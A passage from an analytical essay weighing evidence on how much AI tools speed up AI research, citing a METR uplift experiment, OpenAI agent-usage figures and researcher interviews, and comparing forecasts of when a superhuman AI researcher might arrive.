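METR may already have considered experiment compute in the evidence it couldn't publish. 新智元 notes that the public version leaves out key research inputs. If a company adds compute because AI has made its researchers more productive, that extra compute is also part of research feedback. But the company can't keep moving chips from other uses to experiments for long, so this part of the acceleration is less likely to continue.

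Tadepalli also pointed to Google DeepMind. Many people had dismissed it because they expected better internal models to help Anthropic and OpenAI get further ahead, but its Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks. This is some evidence that AI research automation has not given those two companies a decisive advantage, though DeepMind might still be behind internally.

### Other evidence from late 2026

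A randomised experiment avoids the problems of self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

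Like OpenAI's survey, this test compares a newer AI with an older one, so the gain over having no AI should be larger. Its result is well above the survey's 1.3. However, it was a small-scale trial of the method on a single engineering task with an obvious measure of success, where AI probably helps most. It can't show how much faster a whole company finds better algorithms.

OpenAI has also published figures on how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, they logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday, according to *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026). Tunguz, a venture capitalist, suggested that much of the gain might come from software that works around the clock. The figure counts how long agents run and does not measure how useful their work is, so it would imply an uplift of 3 only if an agent's workday were as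 useful as a person's.

Interviews with Anthropic's researchers help explain how AI could speed up research without having great judgment. One told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run, and that AI made more of them worth trying. Others gave agents as many as ten ideas at once. Running more experiments also makes experiment compute more valuable, as Tadepalli argued.

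### Between the two positions

Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction, but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. METR's findings didn't surprise him, because the AI companies had been describing similar progress for months. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

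The report strongly persuaded Davidson that AI research would be automated sooner, but only moderately raised Davidson's estimate of the chance that takeoff would accelerate afterwards. Some algorithms may work only in larger training runs, in which case faster research on the same chips would eventually stop producing improvements. Davidson also thought part of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which can happen without AI doing the research.

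Mowshowitz's position seems the best supported. The evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is fairly strong, but the evidence for a 1.7-fold contribution from AI is much weaker. A forecaster who is unsure about that contribution should move the SAR date earlier, but not all the way to the date from the filtered simulation. If nobody deliberately slows AI down, Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, 16 months after the SAR in AI 2027.
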